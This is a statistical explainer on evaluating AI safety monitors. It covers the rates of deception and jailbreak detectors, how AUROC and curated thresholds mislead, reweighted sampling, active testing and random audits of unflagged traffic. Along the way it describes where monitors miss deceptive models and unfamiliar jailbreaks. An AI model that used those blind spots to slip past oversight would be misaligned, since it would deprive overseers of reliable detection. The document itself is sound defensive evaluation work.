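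Which is closer depends on how much of the internal dataset was deceptive, which the August 2025 system card does not state. If half of it was, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% would imply a false-positive rate of 0.84 × 0.19 ÷ 0.81 = 19.7%. At that rate, the monitor would have flagged at least 19.7% of the traffic, but it flagged 2.1%. So either deceptive conversations made up much less than half the dataset, or its benign conversations were much harder to classify than ordinary ones.

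The table shows what other shares would imply if recall and the false-positive rate were the same on the dataset and the traffic.

| Deceptive share of the dataset | False-positive rate | True rate of deception in traffic | Precision on traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 81% |
| 6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 41% |
| 8% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 50% | 19.7% | Impossible | Impossible |

The highest possible share of positives in the dataset is about 9.6%, because above that the false positives alone would exceed the 2.1% of responses that the monitor flagged. Test sets for rare behaviour usually contain a much larger share, so the dataset's benign conversations were probably unusually hard to classify. In that case, the dataset can't be used to estimate the monitor's precision on traffic. OpenAI could estimate that precision by reading a few hundred randomly chosen flagged responses.

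Recall may also differ in real traffic, because OpenAI's figures combine many types of deception, some of them minor, and the mix there may be different.

OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-5-thinking deceives users less than o3 is better supported than either model's estimated deception rate. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's responses, 2.3 times the share it flagged for gpt-5-thinking. If the false-positive rate was 1.3% for both models, true deception fell from about 4.3% to 1.0%, a larger drop than the one in flagged responses. The comparison would be misleading if the monitor raised fewer false flags on gpt-5-thinking for a reason unrelated to deception, such as a different style of reasoning.

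### The same conversion for jailbreaks

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed among users who are nearly all benign. It scores responses using a safety model's internal activations, estimates the share that score above a threshold, and multiplies that share by precision ÷ recall. It measures this ratio once, on labelled data.

Wang and colleagues state that this is exact if precision and recall stay constant across the population. That may be reasonable for recall, but precision changes with the base rate unless the monitor flags almost no benign cases. Their error analysis shows that if one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and benign users' responses pass the threshold a thousandth as often as attackers' harmful responses do, the estimated jailbreak rate is double the true one.

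The ratio also failed to transfer between kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues first measured it on jailbreaks from PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. When they applied it to jailbreaks in the style of another method, GCG, the estimate was about 42% too low. Measuring the ratio again on the GCG-style jailbreaks reduced the error to 2.9%. This correction works for known attacks, but an evaluator has no labelled examples of a kind of attack that nobody has noticed yet.

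### Thresholds set on curated benign data

Many developers choose a monitor's threshold by deciding how many false flags they can tolerate. They run the monitor on a collection of benign cases and set the threshold so that it flags, say, 5% of them. This makes the false-positive rate 5% on that collection, but the rate may be very different on real traffic.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this for jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of ordinary instructions, then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. Across four language models, a detector called MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign prompts in one collection of real traffic. On a second collection, the false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

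Part of the excess could be chance, since each threshold was set from only 200 curated prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could explain false-positive rates up to about 9%, but most of the observed rates were higher, mainly because the curated prompts had lower scores than real ones. MTK's examples of benign behaviour also came from the same curated source, which probably made its scores for such prompts especially low.

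Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered recall. With the Llama-2 model, average recall across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. A paper that reported 96.5% recall at a 5% false-positive rate would combine two figures that the detector could not achieve together on real traffic.

At a base rate of 0.2% and a recall of 96.5%, a false-positive rate of 5% would give a precision of 3.7%. The actual false-positive rate with Llama-2 was 23.6%, which lowers the precision to 0.8%.

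A threshold can also fail when the monitor receives unfamiliar inputs. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names in their test set to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools, the false-positive rate of their simple detector rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The rate for a more accurate detector, a neural network that reads the sequence of calls, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. In the other direction, the cyber-misuse probe of Alfano and colleagues flagged far fewer ordinary coding sessions than its threshold was meant to allow.

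Once a monitor is running, developers can check its expected false-positive rate against its flag rate without labelling more examples. When positives are rare, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the share of all traffic that the monitor flags. If a developer expected a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the monitor flags 3% of traffic, either the threshold produces far more false positives than expected or the behaviour is far more common than they thought.

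### Counting false flags per turn

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how much deception a monitor catches. In the AgentDecept benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims in agents' reports and tested it on 37 deceptive trajectories (records of complete tasks) and 295 others. The probe caught 18.9% of the deceptive trajectories with the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, 56.8% at 2%, and all of them at 5%.

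An evaluator can't put these figures straight into the formula, because recall is the share of deceptive trajectories that the probe catches, while the false-positive rate is the share of neutral turns that it flags. Trajectories in the benchmark average 16 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 2% false-positive rate per turn would mean that the probe falsely flags at least one turn in about 28% of honest 16-turn trajectories. Errors probably cluster in certain trajectories, so the real figure is likely to be lower.

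At a base rate of 1%, a monitor with a recall of 56.8% and a false-positive rate of 2% would have a precision of 22%. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 28%, its precision would be 2%.

### What AUROC leaves out

Many papers summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from the strictest setting to the loosest. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random benign one.

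AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because it compares one positive case with one benign case however rare positives are. This makes it convenient for comparing monitors tested on different mixtures, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still have very low precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's actions serve the user's request. With one model, its AUROC on recorded agent runs was 0.930. Under its standard decision rule, it flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the benign ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 9.6%.

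AUROC also covers every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use. A monitor of rare behaviour may need a false-positive rate well below 1%, but that range makes up less than a hundredth of the area under the curve. A monitor that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1%, and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.99. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision could never exceed about 9%.

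Real detectors can come close to this. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK with Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.918 on one kind of jailbreak, yet caught only 0.2% of those attacks at the threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' benign prompts. With Llama-2, its recall on the same kind of attack went from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. At a stricter false-positive target of 1%, none of the detectors that read internal signals had an average recall above 41.6%, although their average AUROCs reached 0.962. Zhang and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but missed four-fifths of deceptive trajectories at its strictest setting.

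AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can stay high when a particular threshold stops working. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on agents' work in four fields and tested it on a fifth, repeating this for each field. They set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On email tasks the detector's AUROC was 0.950, but its recall was 62%. On banking tasks its AUROC was 0.917 and its recall 34.5%. In both fields the detector still ranked most attacks above most benign sessions, but many attacks scored below the threshold set on the training data.

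## Reweighting a sample that was not drawn evenly

If the evaluator drew the cases at random and knows each one's chance of selection, reweighting can also correct an unrepresentative choice of positives or benign cases, which adjusting for the base rate cannot do. A labelled case with a one in five chance of selection stands for five cases in the traffic, and a case with a one in 250 chance stands for 250.

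### Weights from inclusion probabilities

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson method, after a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. Each labelled case *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ equal to one divided by its inclusion probability. To estimate how many cases of some kind the population contains, the evaluator adds up the weights of the labelled cases of that kind. The estimate is right on average. For example, a case with an inclusion probability of 20% counts as five when it is sampled and zero when it is not, so it contributes one on average.

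Precision and recall are ratios of two such totals. With *y* = 1 for a positive and *f* = 1 for a flagged case, and with Σ for the sum over all labelled cases,

precision ≈ Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*f*ᵢ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

recall ≈ Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*f*ᵢ ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

A ratio of two unbiased estimates is slightly biased in small samples. Sawade and colleagues show that, for a weighted error rate of the same form, this bias shrinks faster than the random error as the number of labels grows.

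The procedure has five steps:

1. Give every case in the target population an inclusion probability above zero.
2. Draw cases at random with those probabilities, and store each case's probability when it is drawn.
3. Label every selected case, including the awkward ones.
4. Weight the labels and compute the ratios.
5. Compute an interval from the weighted labels.

The second step is easy to neglect because the probabilities seem recoverable later. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations, stores each message's sampling group and, by design, never recomputes it. Readers can therefore check the sample as well as the labels.

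### A weighted sample from the million conversations

In the example, 5,000 conversations score near the monitor's threshold. Labels from this band alone gave a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%. Suppose the team instead labels 1,000 random conversations from the band and 4,000 from the other 995,000.

| | In the band | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Labelled | 1,000 | 4,000 |
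| Inclusion probability | 20% | 0.402% |
| Weight | 5 | 248.75 |
| Labelled positives, on average | 100 | 6.0 |
| Labelled positives that the monitor flagged | 50 | 3.8 |
| All labelled flags | 200 | 5.6 |

Without weights, the 5,000 labels give a precision of 54 ÷ 206 = 26% and a recall of 54 ÷ 106 = 51%. With weights, the flagged positives total 50 × 5 + 3.82 × 248.75 = 1,200, all flags total 2,400 and all positives total 2,000. This gives the correct precision of 50% and recall of 60%.

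Those are averages over many possible samples, and a single sample can be far off. Only about six labelled flags and about six labelled positives come from outside the band. The recall estimate is 62% if the monitor flagged four of those six positives, but 38% if it flagged two.

The standard errors show how large this uncertainty is. With R̂ and P̂ for the estimated recall and precision, they are approximately

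for recall: √(Σ*w*ᵢ²*y*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − R̂)²) ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ

for precision: √(Σ*w*ᵢ²*f*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − P̂)²) ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% interval. In the example, the margin is about 29 points either way for recall and 24 for precision. A plain random sample of 5,000 conversations would give margins of 30 and 28. Concentrating on the band narrowed the margins only slightly because the band contains a quarter of the positives, and most of the uncertainty comes from the positives outside it.

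The team estimates precision by dividing the weighted count of flagged positives by the weighted count of flags, which gives a margin of 24 points. Dividing by the exact number of flags, which the team knows is 2,400, would widen the margin to about 40 points. A sample that happens to contain too many flags usually contains too many flagged positives as well, so the errors partly cancel when both counts come from the sample.

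The interval can also miss the true recall. About one sample in nine contains no missed positives from outside the band. If such a sample has four flagged positives from outside the band, the recall estimate is 83% and the interval runs from 72% to 95%, which excludes the true 60%. Sawade and colleagues saw an extreme version of this in small samples with no errors, where the interval shrank to a point. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

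Weighting is less fragile when the evaluator wants only precision and samples only flags. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) describes an audit of flags for people who may appear in both the training and test data of a face-recognition system. Reviewers checked 10 flags from each of six similarity bands, plus 20 more from each of the two bands closest to the cut-off, where they expected the most errors. Overall precision is the average of the precision in each band, weighted by the number of flags in that band.

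### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this loss comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ*w*ᵢ)² ÷ Σ*w*ᵢ²

If all weights are equal, this is the number of labels. If one case has nearly all the weight, it is close to one.

An evaluator should calculate the effective sample size separately for the positives and for the flags, because recall depends only on the positives and precision only on the flags. In the example, the effective sample size is about 4,040 for all 5,000 labels but only about 11 for the 106 or so positives, because six of them carry three-quarters of the weight. That is close to the 10 positives that 5,000 random labels would yield. For the 206 labelled flags, the effective sample size is about 16.

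A common remedy is to cap the largest weights. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for checking content quality that passes low-risk items automatically and audits some of them. It uses logged audit probabilities to estimate the share of bad items passed, caps extreme weights, and reports the unweighted figure as a secondary check.

Clipping, which means capping the largest weights, reduces the random error but brings back part of the bias. If the team capped the weights at 50, the estimates would average 34% for precision and 55% for recall, between the raw figures and the true ones. Labelling more of the cases with large weights is better, if the team has the resources.

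### Choosing the probabilities

Sawade and colleagues worked out which probabilities minimise the error in a classifier's estimated error rate. If E is the overall error rate and *e* the chance that the verdict on a particular case is wrong, the best probability is proportional to

√((1 − 2E)*e* + E²)

Neither quantity is known in advance, so they used the classifier's own confidence to estimate both. They tested the method on a spam filter trained on older emails and applied to newer ones. Labelling 70 emails chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate of the error rate as labelling 200 random ones.

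When errors are rare, the formula makes uncertain cases much more likely to be drawn. The example monitor's verdict is wrong on 0.2% of conversations, so a conversation with a 50% chance of a wrong verdict is about 350 times as likely to be drawn as one on which the monitor seems certain. Any confident mistake that enters the sample will therefore carry a very large weight.

Estimating recall requires different sampling probabilities. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for them from a second 2010 paper by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer. If *c* is the chance that a case is positive and R is the recall, the best probability of drawing a case is proportional to (1 − R)√*c* if it was flagged and R√*c* if it was not. For precision, the same formula gives unflagged cases a probability of zero, because they don't affect precision.

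In the example, the recall formula would assign about 92% of the labels to unflagged conversations outside the band, where 550 misses are scattered among 993,600 conversations. With 5,000 labels, the margin of error would fall from 29 points to about 21, which would take about 10,000 labels with random sampling. The gain is modest because the grouping does little to narrow down where those misses are.

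Better scores would help much more. If 500 of the 550 misses were among 20,000 conversations that the team could identify by score, 5,000 labels would give a margin of about 10 points and be worth about 45,000 random ones. (Both calculations assume that the team already knows roughly how many positives each group contains.)

Marchant and Rubinstein's method does not rely entirely on such prior knowledge. It draws cases in batches and uses the labels from each batch to update its estimate of where the positives are. It works for any measure that can be built from averages, including precision, recall and precision–recall curves. They ran it 1,000 times on each of seven datasets, the most unbalanced of which had 3,381 benign cases for every positive. After 2,000 labels, its error in estimating F1 was the lowest or tied for lowest on six of the seven.

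On a set of 53,753 pairs of database records, random sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that deliberately sampled some pairs more than others. But random sampling was competitive where the classes were more balanced, so an evaluator of a common behaviour such as refusal may not need a more elaborate method.

Poms and colleagues worked with image classifiers for categories that make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. A classifier's raw scores are often poor estimates of the chance that an image is a positive, so the researchers used each batch of labels to correct the scores before choosing the next batch. Their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods to estimate F1 equally well.

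They also found that labels chosen for one classifier could be used to test another, with a mean squared error at most twice that of labels chosen for the classifier being tested. A company could similarly reuse a weighted sample to compare two monitors.

One of their shortcuts would be dangerous for a safety monitor. To save labels, they sampled only from the highest-scoring images. The range began at six times the number of images the classifier had marked as positive and grew with each batch. They acknowledge that this could miss false negatives, but found that the reduction in random error outweighed the bias. In the million-conversation example, the first range would be the top 14,400 conversations. It would include nearly all the flagged positives and the misses in the band but almost none of the other 550 misses, so the estimated recall would be about 83%.

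Steering the sample can also improve estimates of false positives. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) tested models for detecting duplicate questions. Their test set had 8.5 billion question pairs, and only one in 190,000 was a duplicate. They counted errors on about 12.8 million pairs of similar questions, where they expected more false positives, and on a random sample of the other non-duplicates. They then used weights to combine the counts. At a threshold that caught 20% of duplicates, no model trained on the usual balanced data had a precision above 3.5%.

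A simpler approach is to divide the cases into score ranges and draw the same number from each. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated this for a text classifier with a recall of 0.950, drawing 60 cases from each of ten ranges. After weighting, the recall estimates averaged 0.951 with a spread of 0.014. Random sampling gave nearly the same average, 0.952, but a wider spread of 0.034. The simplest version of this design draws separately from flagged and unflagged cases.

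Any of these methods can give some cases such a small probability of being drawn that a single one dominates the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low failure rates of language models, prevents this by mixing some ordinary random draws into the steered ones, a technique called defensive sampling. If a tenth of the draws are ordinary, no case can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a purely random sample.

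That limit may still be too high. If the team in the example drew 500 conversations at random from all the traffic and took the other 4,500 from the band, each conversation outside the band would have a weight of about 2,000. A single positive from outside the band would then count for as much as all the positives in the traffic, and nearly half of all samples would contain no positives from outside the band.

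### When each choice depends on earlier labels

Many evaluators choose cases one at a time, using the labels so far to decide what to label next. Each new draw comes only from the cases not yet labelled. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that weighting each draw by one over its probability gives a biased estimate here, and that the bias can persist however many labels the evaluator collects.

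Their solution starts from the fact that the evaluator already knows the results for the labelled cases. The latest draw has to represent only the remaining cases, and the known results can be added to it. This gives one unbiased estimate after each draw. Averaging these estimates in suitable proportions gives the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, in which the *m*th case labelled has the weight

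*v*ₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − *m*) × [1/((N − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1]

where

- N is the number of cases in the pool;
- M is the total number of cases labelled;
- *q*ₘ is the probability, at that step, of choosing the case that was chosen.

The weights are all 1 if every remaining case is equally likely to be chosen at each step, or if the evaluator labels the whole pool, in whatever order. With 5,000 labels from a million conversations, a case chosen at twice the average probability has a weight of about 0.5.

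Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE gives an unbiased estimate of the average of any function of the cases. An evaluator can therefore use it to estimate the numerator and denominator of precision or recall, then divide. Evaluators who return each case to the pool after drawing it, as Marchant and Rubinstein do, can use ordinary weights instead of LURE, as long as each weight uses the case's probability of selection at the time it was drawn.

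The proof requires every remaining case to have some chance of being picked at every step. Many active-learning strategies break this condition because they always take the highest-ranked case. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a case at random with a small fixed probability and following the strategy otherwise.

### Active testing of language models

Active testing means choosing which test cases to label so that a small number gives an accurate estimate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation enough to make this practical for large models. It uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict where the model under test will do badly, favours those cases for labelling, and corrects for the uneven selection with LURE. The surrogate sees a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. A surrogate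 with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model ten times as large.

Across four text-classification datasets, the method reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. It failed in one case because of wrong labels. A large surrogate directed the sampling towards reviews on which the tested model seemed badly wrong, but often the label was wrong instead, as it was for 75% of the 45 reviews with the most extreme scores. The same could happen with a monitor, since sampling the cases where it seems most wrong will also pick up labelling errors.

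*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that LURE did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. The paper attributes this to LURE's case-by-case weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model, that question is unlikely to be selected, but if it is, its large weight dominates the estimate.

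They therefore sort questions into five groups by how much the surrogate's answers vary in meaning, and draw at random within each group. They label a larger share of the questions in groups with more varied answers. All questions in a group have the same weight, so one bad prediction matters less. On four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

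*Generative Active Testing* (2026) also produced large weights in one version of its method, which first chose a cluster of questions and then a question within it. Multiplying the probabilities of the two choices gave extremely small numbers, and the weighted estimates had high error. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) extends LURE by adding a model's predictions to the estimate, but still requires every unlabelled case to have a chance of being chosen at each step.

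The reductions in labelling in these studies are small next to the tenfold reductions that Poms and colleagues report, probably because the tasks are so different. Berrada and colleagues estimate a model's average loss and Liu and colleagues its average performance, and every randomly chosen label helps to estimate an average. Steering the choice of examples can help much more when the target is a monitor's recall on rare behaviour, but it helps little if the surrogate misses the same positives as the monitor.

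### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. Each item's chance in a single draw is proportional to

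views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, and ε is a small constant that keeps every item eligible. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the weights undo the steering. (Dobi and colleagues analyse this labeller's mistakes separately.)

The risk score is used only to choose what gets labelled, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the scores progressively worse at separating violations from other content. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval became up to 63% wider. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side to check that the estimates agree.

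For three kinds of violation, steering by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. Too much steering is harmful, however. The simulation varied an exponent on the risk score, with 10,000 labels each time:

| Exponent on the risk score | Width of interval, relative to exponent 1 | Effective sample size, as a share of labels |
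|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | about 1.85 | not stated |
| 1 (used in production) | 1 | about 43% |
| 2 | about 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.9 | about 1% |

With an exponent of 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but a few items with extreme weights dominated each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations. They track the number of violations as well as the effective sample size. When they degraded the scores, the number of violations in the sample fell by more than half, but the effective sample size hardly changed.

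Pinterest's system measures how common violations are. The same sample could also measure recall, the share of violations a monitor catches, if the evaluator recorded whether the monitor had flagged each item. It would then be wise to set each item's chance of selection using a different model's scores, because the monitor's own scores would give the lowest chance to the violations it was most confident were harmless. The evaluator would also have to choose between counting items and counting views. Weighting by views measures the monitor's share of caught views of harmful items, which could be high even if it missed most of the items themselves.

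### When reweighting fails

Reweighting cannot account for cases that had no chance of being selected. If the team labelled all 5,000 conversations in the band and nothing else, it would find 500 positives, of which the monitor had flagged 250. The monitor also raised 1,400 flags outside the band. If all of these were correct and the monitor missed nothing outside the band, recall would be 1,650 ÷ 1,900 = 87%. That is the highest possible value, and the true one could be close to zero. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, notes that recovering the missing part requires outside evidence or assumptions, and that a range may be better than an unsupported single figure.

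An evaluator who did not log the selection probabilities can sometimes reconstruct them from the sampling code and the original scores. Scores from an updated monitor can't replace the original ones, because they may put the conversations in different groups. If someone picked the cases by browsing, there may be no selection probabilities to reconstruct.

Estimating selection probabilities afterwards from the features of the selected cases is possible but risky. *Beyond survivorship bias* explains that this requires assuming selection was unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded features. People who choose interesting transcripts to label have usually read part of them, so the assumption is unlikely to hold.

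Reweighting can also fail after a random draw. Suppose reviewers in the example skip half the missed positives from outside the band because they are hard to judge. The original weights would then give an average recall of about 1,200 ÷ 1,725 = 70%, and the problem would not show up in the logged probabilities.

Mixing a random sample with cases found by a search causes a similar problem. *RealCompanion* has 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether a reply requires memory of earlier conversations, and 373 found by searching for messages whose replies do. It calculates rates for ordinary traffic from the first set only, because a rate from the pooled messages would describe neither ordinary traffic nor the messages the search covered.

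Red-team attacks and synthetic positives have no inclusion probability. Evaluators can still weight them by how common they think each kind of attack is, but the result depends on that guess. A monitor that catches 90% of blatant attacks and 30% of subtle ones has a recall of 60% if half of real attacks are blatant, and 36% if a tenth are.

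## Random audits of flagged and unflagged traffic

In a random audit, people or models label conversations drawn at random from the target population, including ones the monitor did not flag. This is a simple weighted sample in which flagged conversations have one probability of being drawn and the rest have another. It can find positives that keyword lists, score cut-offs and red teams would all miss.

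### How to run an audit

1. Choose the population, the period and the unit to count (such as a conversation or an agent's session) before looking at any results.
2. Run one version of the monitor, at one threshold, on everything in that population. Count the flagged and unflagged cases.
3. Draw a random sample from each group.
4. Mix the samples together and label them without showing the monitor's verdict.
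5. In each group, multiply the number of positives found by the size of the group, then divide by the number of labels.
6. Keep the labelled cases out of the monitor's training data, and don't use them to tune it.

Even a flawless audit supports conclusions only about the population it samples. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity evaluations covered 141,000 transcripts. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a later scan of about 481 million transcripts found an incident that the first review had missed.

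Hiding the monitor's verdict from labellers takes care. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers who search large document collections, Grossman and Cormack (2020) warn that even the order in which documents appear can influence labellers. A transcript can also reveal the verdict, for example through a notice that the monitor blocked a response. The evaluator has to remove such notices before anyone labels the conversation.

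Developers can easily get the last step wrong, because they naturally want to fix the misses an audit finds. Once they have trained the monitor on those cases, its results on them no longer represent its results on new traffic.

### Why recall is the hard part

Suppose the evaluator in the million-conversation example labels 400 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
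|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,400 | 997,600 |
| Labelled | 400 | 5,000 |
| Positives found, on average | 200 | 4 |
| Conversations each label stands for | 6 | about 200 |
| Estimated positives | 1,200 | about 800 |

The 400 flagged labels give a precision of 50%, to within about 5 percentage points. Recall is 1,200 ÷ (1,200 + 800) = 60%, but the 800 is extrapolated from only four conversations. The evaluator could easily have found two or six by chance.

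| Positives found among 5,000 unflagged cases | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 100% | 62% to 100% |
| 2 | 15% | 75% | 45% to 96% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 37% to 85% |
| 6 | 10% | 50% | 32% to 73% |
| 8 | 3% | 43% | 28% to 64% |

These intervals treat the 1,200 caught positives as known, since the uncertainty in that number adds little to their width. They also assume the labels are correct, but a single benign conversation wrongly labelled as positive would add 200 to the estimated number of misses.

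Even after labelling every flagged item, the evaluator would need to label about 110,000 unflagged items to estimate recall to within 5 points. This is a modest improvement on the 184,000 labels needed for a sample drawn from all the traffic.

Sample-size calculators can hide this problem. Grossman and Cormack describe lawyers who habitually sample about 2,400 documents because a calculator gives that size for a 2% margin of error. The 2% is a share of the whole collection, not of the relevant documents in it. For the unflagged conversations in the example, 2% is about 20,000 conversations, or 25 times the number of positives the monitor missed.

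Another approach is to estimate the total number of positives from a random sample of all traffic, then divide the number the monitor caught by that total. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) discusses a document search that used this method when only about 0.13% of documents were relevant, and notes how variable the estimated total was. In the example, 5,000 random labels yield ten positives on average. About 7% of the time they yield five or fewer, which makes the estimated recall at least 120%.

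### Splitting the unflagged cases by score

An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by ranking the unflagged conversations with a second model and sampling more heavily from the most suspicious ones. Suppose the top 10,000 conversations contain 600 of the 800 misses.

| | Top 10,000 | Other 987,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed positives | 600 | 200 |
| Labelled | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Positives found, on average | 60 | 0.8 |
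| Conversations each label stands for | 10 | about 247 |
| Standard error of the estimated number missed | 75 | 222 |

The standard error for each group is *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *N* is the group's size, *p* its share of positives and *n* the number of labels. Because the samples are independent, the standard error for the total is √(75² + 222²) ≈ 235. Without the split, 5,000 labels gave a standard error of about 400.

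Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower-ranked conversations, where the evaluator will usually find zero, one or two positives. If the top group yields its expected 60 positives, the recall estimate is 67% if the evaluator finds none in the rest, 59% with one and 52% with two. Finding none is the most likely result, with a probability of 44%, and it overstates the monitor's recall.

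Dividing the same 5,000 labels differently would hardly help, since the best division has a standard error of about 232. Labelling all 10,000 top-ranked conversations, in addition to the 4,000 others, would only lower the standard error to 222. The evaluator needs either many more labels from the lower-ranked group or a ranking that leaves fewer misses there to do much better.

### What it means to find no positives

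If a share *p* of cases are positive, the chance that *n* random cases include no positives is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Finding no positives in *n* cases therefore excludes rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

An audit needs about 100,000 clean cases to rule out a misbehaviour rate of 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for a sample of roughly 100,000 conversations. If the true rate of some misbehaviour is 0.003%, there is a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in that sample.

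Some published limits are slightly higher than the rule of three gives because they come from two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one. This changes the 3 in the rule to about 3.7. Grossman and Cormack calculate that finding no relevant documents in a sample of 1,600 excludes rates above 0.23%, while the rule of three would give 0.19%.

In the example, an audit that found no misses in 5,000 unflagged conversations would give an upper limit of about 600 total misses, which implies a recall of at least 67% (or 62% with the two-sided limit). Both recall figures are too high, since true recall is 60%. About one audit in 50 would find no misses, which is within the error rate that 95% confidence allows.

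A clean audit is also more reassuring when the monitor has caught more positives. Even if 100,000 randomly sampled unflagged conversations are all labelled clean, the monitor could still be missing up to 30 positives per million conversations. Recall would then be at least 97% for a monitor that caught 1,200 positives in a million conversations, but could be as low as 50% for one that caught 30.

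The rule also assumes the cases are independent. One hundred turns from a single conversation are much weaker evidence than one turn from each of 100 conversations, because a user who is misusing the model may do so throughout.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to correct for verification bias, which arises when doctors give the definitive test mostly to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) sets out one such method, the Begg–Greenes correction. The researcher splits patients into those with positive and those with negative first tests. In each group, the researcher finds the share of verified patients who have the disease and applies it to the unverified ones.

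Applying the correction to the audit gives an estimated 4/5,000 × 992,600 ≈ 794 positives among the unlabelled conversations that the monitor did not flag. Adding the four already found gives 798 misses. The 2,000 unlabelled flagged conversations contain an estimated 1,000 positives. Adding the 200 already found gives 1,200, so the estimated recall is again 60%.

The correction is less reliable when doctors choose which patients to verify. El Chamieh and colleagues studied a needle test for breast cancer that was negative for 771 tumours. Doctors checked 139 of these with histology, the definitive examination of tissue, and found 24 cancers (17%). The correction applies that 17% rate to the other 632 tumours, which implies about 109 more cancers. But follow-up scans of 472 of those 632 tumours found only one cancer.

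Scans are less accurate than histology, but they are unlikely to have missed about 80 cancers. Doctors also ordered histology when an examination or scan looked suspicious, so the 139 were probably not typical. The correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86%, which is probably too low. A random audit avoids this problem because nobody chooses which unflagged cases to check.

Even with random selection, a few cases can change the estimated sensitivity substantially. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical study of 500 patients in which doctors check 40 of the 400 who tested negative for the disease. Corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of the 40 have the disease, 77% if two do, 87% if one does and 100% if none do.

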